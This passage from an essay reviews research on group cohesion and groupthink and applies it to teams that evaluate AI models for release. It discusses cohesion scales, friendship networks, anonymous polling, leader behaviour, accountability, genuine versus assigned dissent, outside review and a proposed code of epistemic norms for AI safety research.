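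After Chang and Bordia dropped two items, the social scale had a reliability of about 0.76, but the task scale had only about 0.61, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Carless and De Paola (2000), in *The measurement of cohesion in work teams*, had similar trouble with 120 employees of an Australian public-sector organisation. None of the four statistical models they tried fitted the answers, so they revised the scale. Chang and Bordia conclude from this and other work outside sport that the evidence generally supports the split between task and social cohesion, but not the one between individual attraction and group integration. A research team should therefore probably use the two broad scores and ignore the finer ones.

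Even the two broad scores need some caution. Haugen and colleagues found high correlations between the scales among 333 Norwegian athletes, so a difference of half a point in a team of six means very little. Averages can also hide a split. Six people who all answer 6 have the same average as four who answer 8 and two who answer 2, but two people in the second team are barely attached to it.

A high score on the cohesion questionnaire doesn't show that members criticise each other's work. *The nuances of the group environment*, a study of 437 athletes, found less conflict over the task among people who scored higher on any of the four scales. The correlation was strongest for individual attraction to the task (−0.43) and weakest for individual attraction to the social side (−0.18). Committed members may argue less because they agree or because they have stopped looking for problems, and a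 team can't tell which from the questionnaire. The questionnaire also has no scale for group identification, so a team would need to add questions to measure it.

### Two teams with the same total

Suppose two invented teams test AI models for the same institute. One consists of old friends who have lost interest in the project, and the other of new hires who care about it a great deal. Their average answers are:

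| Scale | Old friends | New hires |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attraction, social (5 items) | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Group integration, social (4 items) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Individual attraction, task (4 items) | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Group integration, task (5 items) | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Total points over 18 items | 108 | 108 |

The team of old friends averages 7.8 on the social items and 4.2 on the task items, while the team of new hires averages 4.0 and 8.0. Both teams average 6 per item overall, so a manager who looked only at the overall score would think them equally cohesive.

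The old friends resemble the groups that came last at finding the right answer in Zaccaro and McCoy's experiment, while the new hires resemble the groups that reported the fewest symptoms of groupthink in Bernthal and Insko's. The manager might give the old friends a project they care about, and give the new hires more time to get to know each other, since people can be slow to criticise colleagues they hardly know. A team-building weekend for both groups would mostly strengthen friendships that the old friends already have.

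### Who is friends with whom, and who says what in private

The questionnaire measures how friendly a team is overall, but not which members are friends. A team can find this out by adding one question, "Which of your colleagues do you regularly spend time with outside work?"

Two teams with the same number of friendships can differ in how many people are able to review a colleague's work without judging a friend's. Suppose two teams of six each have six pairs of friends out of 15 possible pairs. In the first team, everyone has two friends, so if one person designs a test, three colleagues could review it without judging a friend's work. In the second, four people are all friends with each other and the remaining two have no friends on the team. If one of the four designs a test, only those two can review it without judging a friend's work, and they have the weakest standing in the group.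 Someone outside the team should collect each member's list of friends, because people may not want to learn that a colleague left them off.

The team can check whether people hold back doubts by comparing what they say anonymously with what they say in front of each other. Before a meeting, the five evaluators might each write down the probability that their test has missed a dangerous ability. Suppose they write 10%, 15%, 40%, 45% and 50%, an average of 32%, but in the meeting they say 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%, an average of 14%.

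That drop could mean that people hid their doubts or that good arguments changed their minds. A second anonymous poll after the meeting helps show which happened. If the average returns to about 30%, people were probably hiding their doubts. If it stays near 14%, they were probably persuaded, though Janis would add that members of a cohesive group can also persuade themselves.

Neither result would show that friendship was responsible. A poll also can't reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed, so the evaluators' private and public answers can match even when all five are wrong.

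### Leaders who keep their preference to themselves

Researchers have tested the leader's behaviour more often than any other safeguard against groupthink. In experiments by Flowers and Leana, groups proposed fewer solutions when the leader pushed her own. Esser describes three more studies. In 1994, Richardson trained one member of each group to lead either directively or non-directively. Groups with non-directive leaders mentioned more facts, took longer to decide, and reported less self-censorship and mindguarding. Fodor and Smith chose leaders by personality and found that groups shared less information and considered fewer solutions under leaders with a strong need for power. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, groups whose leaders promoted a favourite solution discouraged dissent more, but they also considered more alternatives, which groupthink theory doesn't predict.

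Esser considers this evidence relatively consistent, and it is much stronger than the evidence on cohesion. But most of it is about the discussion rather than the decision. Richardson also measured decision quality, and Esser lists no effect of leadership on it. A directive leader in these studies may have done several things at once, such as stating a preference early, pressing for it, and cutting off other ideas, so we can't tell how much a team would gain if its leader spoke last but changed nothing else.

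It takes almost no effort to try, though. It will help less if everyone already knows what the leader wants, as they may well if she has talked about it with them over dinner for a month.

### Answering for the decision

A 1991 experiment by Kroon and colleagues tested whether groups decide better when members know they will have to answer for the decision. Members were accountable individually in some groups, collectively in others, and not at all in the rest. Esser reports that accountable groups found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence the decision, and influence was more evenly spread among them. These groups also made better and less risky decisions. The effects were strongest when members were accountable as individuals.

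The second experiment, in 1992, compared groups of men with groups of women and had more mixed results. Accountable groups of men shared influence more evenly and were more likely to keep questioning their aims and procedures throughout the discussion. Among women, the groups with no accountability shared influence most evenly. Esser reports no effect on decision quality this time. Individual accountability is promising, but the two experiments had partly different results, so a team shouldn't count on it.

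A research team could have each evaluator sign a short statement of her own reasons for or against release, instead of issuing one report in everyone's name. Each evaluator is then accountable for her own judgment, and a friend who disagrees with her has a professional reason to say so.

Accountability could also backfire. Turner and colleagues' labelled groups did worse under the threat of public embarrassment, while Kroon's groups had to answer for a decision. That may be why the results differ. If so, evaluators should have to explain how they reached a judgement without fearing ridicule if it turns out wrong. An evaluator who reports to someone who obviously wants the model released also has a reason to agree with that person.

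### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters had assigned one person to argue for it. They tested three versions of the assigned role, including one in which the others knew that the devil's advocate actually held the view.

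Genuine dissenters led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the three devil's advocates did. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. A likely reason is that people can treat an assigned objection as part of a game. They answer it, feel they have heard the other side, and become more confident. It is harder to dismiss the same objection from someone who risks her colleagues' goodwill by raising it.

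These experiments suggest that a team should look for someone who actually has doubts before it assigns anyone to pretend to have them. They measured people's thinking over a short period, however, and don't show that genuine dissenters improve an organisation's decisions over several years. The anonymous poll can reveal genuine doubts. If one of the five evaluators has written 50%, the chair can tell the group that someone puts the risk that high and ask what could justify it. The others then know that the doubt is real, even if they don't know whose it is.

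The voting rule may also affect decision quality. Esser cites a 1993 study by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. This may be because a unanimity rule gives everyone else a motive to win over the last dissenter or wear her down. A team can avoid this by deciding by majority vote and attaching the minority's reasons to the report.

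### Writing first, stepping aside and asking outsiders

Three other common safeguards have only indirect support. The first is for members to write down their judgements independently before they talk, which should make their errors less correlated. Jarrett reports that groups benefited most from sharing unique information when their discussion was highly structured, and Callaway and Esser's reanalysis also supported adequate procedures in close groups. But neither finding is about written judgements.

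What people write probably matters. If they write only "release" or "don't release", they may spend the meeting defending or just counting their votes, much as the strangers did in Gruenfeld and colleagues' murder mystery. Each evaluator would do better to start with the facts she thinks only she knows, then give the flaw that worries her most, and finally her verdict.

The second safeguard is for people to step aside from decisions about their close friends. Several funders have rules about this, but no experiment seems to have compared the decisions of groups with and without such a rule. A small team that needs what a friend knows can let her answer factual questions in writing while someone else decides.

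The third is outside review. In Moorhead and Montanari's study, groups that were more cut off from outsiders considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions. The study used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how measured variables influence one another, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers assigned some groups to be isolated. The isolated groups also consulted experts more often than the others did, so asking an expert for an opinion may not be enough if the team can ignore it. An outside reviewer is more useful if she doesn't share the team's main assumptions and the team has to reply to her objections in writing before it decides.

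### Documentation in place of trust

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) would apply similar ideas to the whole field. Navaie starts partly from Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and wants researchers to document their claims well enough that strangers can check and challenge them.

The proposed code has eight principles. For example, researchers should register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, and have at least one independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. They should also keep an "uncertainty register", a list of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the result could be wrong. The requirements grow with the stakes. Researchers exploring an early idea would mainly have to label their conjectures, keep a simple register and disclose conflicts of interest,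 while a team whose results will justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight.

The register could especially help a close-knit team, because an evaluator who is reluctant to tell a friend that his test is flawed may find it easier to write the doubt in a list meant for doubts. But the register can't record a doubt that nobody on the team has, so the independent check matters more.

The code would reduce the field's dependence on personal trust without ending it. Under its scoring guide, authors should disclose "relevant conflicts," but the guide doesn't mention friendship. Researchers who want to withhold dangerous details need approval from a committee that includes a reviewer unaffiliated with the study, but that reviewer could still be a close friend of the lead author. The code also recommends devil's advocate roles, the kind of assigned dissent that did worse in Nemeth's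 experiments, but the scoring guide doesn't require them, so a paper could get full marks without one.

Nobody has yet tested whether the code improves research. Navaie applied the scoring guide to eight influential papers, chosen for variety rather than at random, and a second person scored three of them. Their scores matched 83% of the time. This suggests that different people can use the guide in a similar way, but it doesn't show whether papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie calls the code a proposal and "not a validated intervention", and plans to compare similar papers that do and don't follow such practices. Later, a journal, funder or laboratory would adopt the code for one group of projects, which would be compared with a control group.

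In a separate pilot, Navaie found no independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of the central claim in any of ten alignment papers. With so few papers, the true share with such checks could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so authors seem much more willing to admit doubts about their own work than to have someone else test it. This may be partly because independent checks take time and money, and a laboratory that pays for them when its competitors don't can fall behind. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims.

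### Why a team should keep its friendships

Friendships help people enter the field and stay in it, which is a reason not to discourage them even if they can harm decisions. *Community builders should focus more on supporting friendships within their group*, an essay by an effective-altruist organiser in Wellington, New Zealand, argues that moving to more useful work often takes years and can mean going back to university or giving up a secure job. A friend can read a grant application or talk someone through how to resign. She can also bring up a career change without making the other person feel like a resource, and will accept a no.

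The essay credits friendship with much of the Wellington group's success. Between 2018 and the time of writing, five members had gone to work on one of the movement's causes and six more had committed to doing so. Together they made up about half of those who had been fairly involved. There is no comparison group, and the people who stayed long enough to make friends may have been those who were already serious about the work. But one reader replied that without friends in the movement they would very probably not have changed careers, and another said that friendships had kept them involved while they were earning money to donate. Chang and Bordia similarly found that student groups with higher social cohesion were more willing to work together again, though some of that link was inevitable because the measure of willingness included how much members had enjoyed each other's company.

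Another reader objected that a group of close friends can put off newcomers, and that some of the most capable people want advice rather than a social life. This is a good reason not to make friendship a condition of belonging. The essay suggests holding some events with people from outside the movement, which would make the movement less insular. These might be the most useful social events for AI safety researchers, because someone with friends elsewhere risks less by disagreeing with her colleagues.

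Discouraging friendship could also weaken the trust that makes criticism safer. The safeguards change only how the team reaches a decision, so members can stay close friends. For example, two evaluators who share a house can write their judgements separately and let a third colleague review the test that one of them designed.
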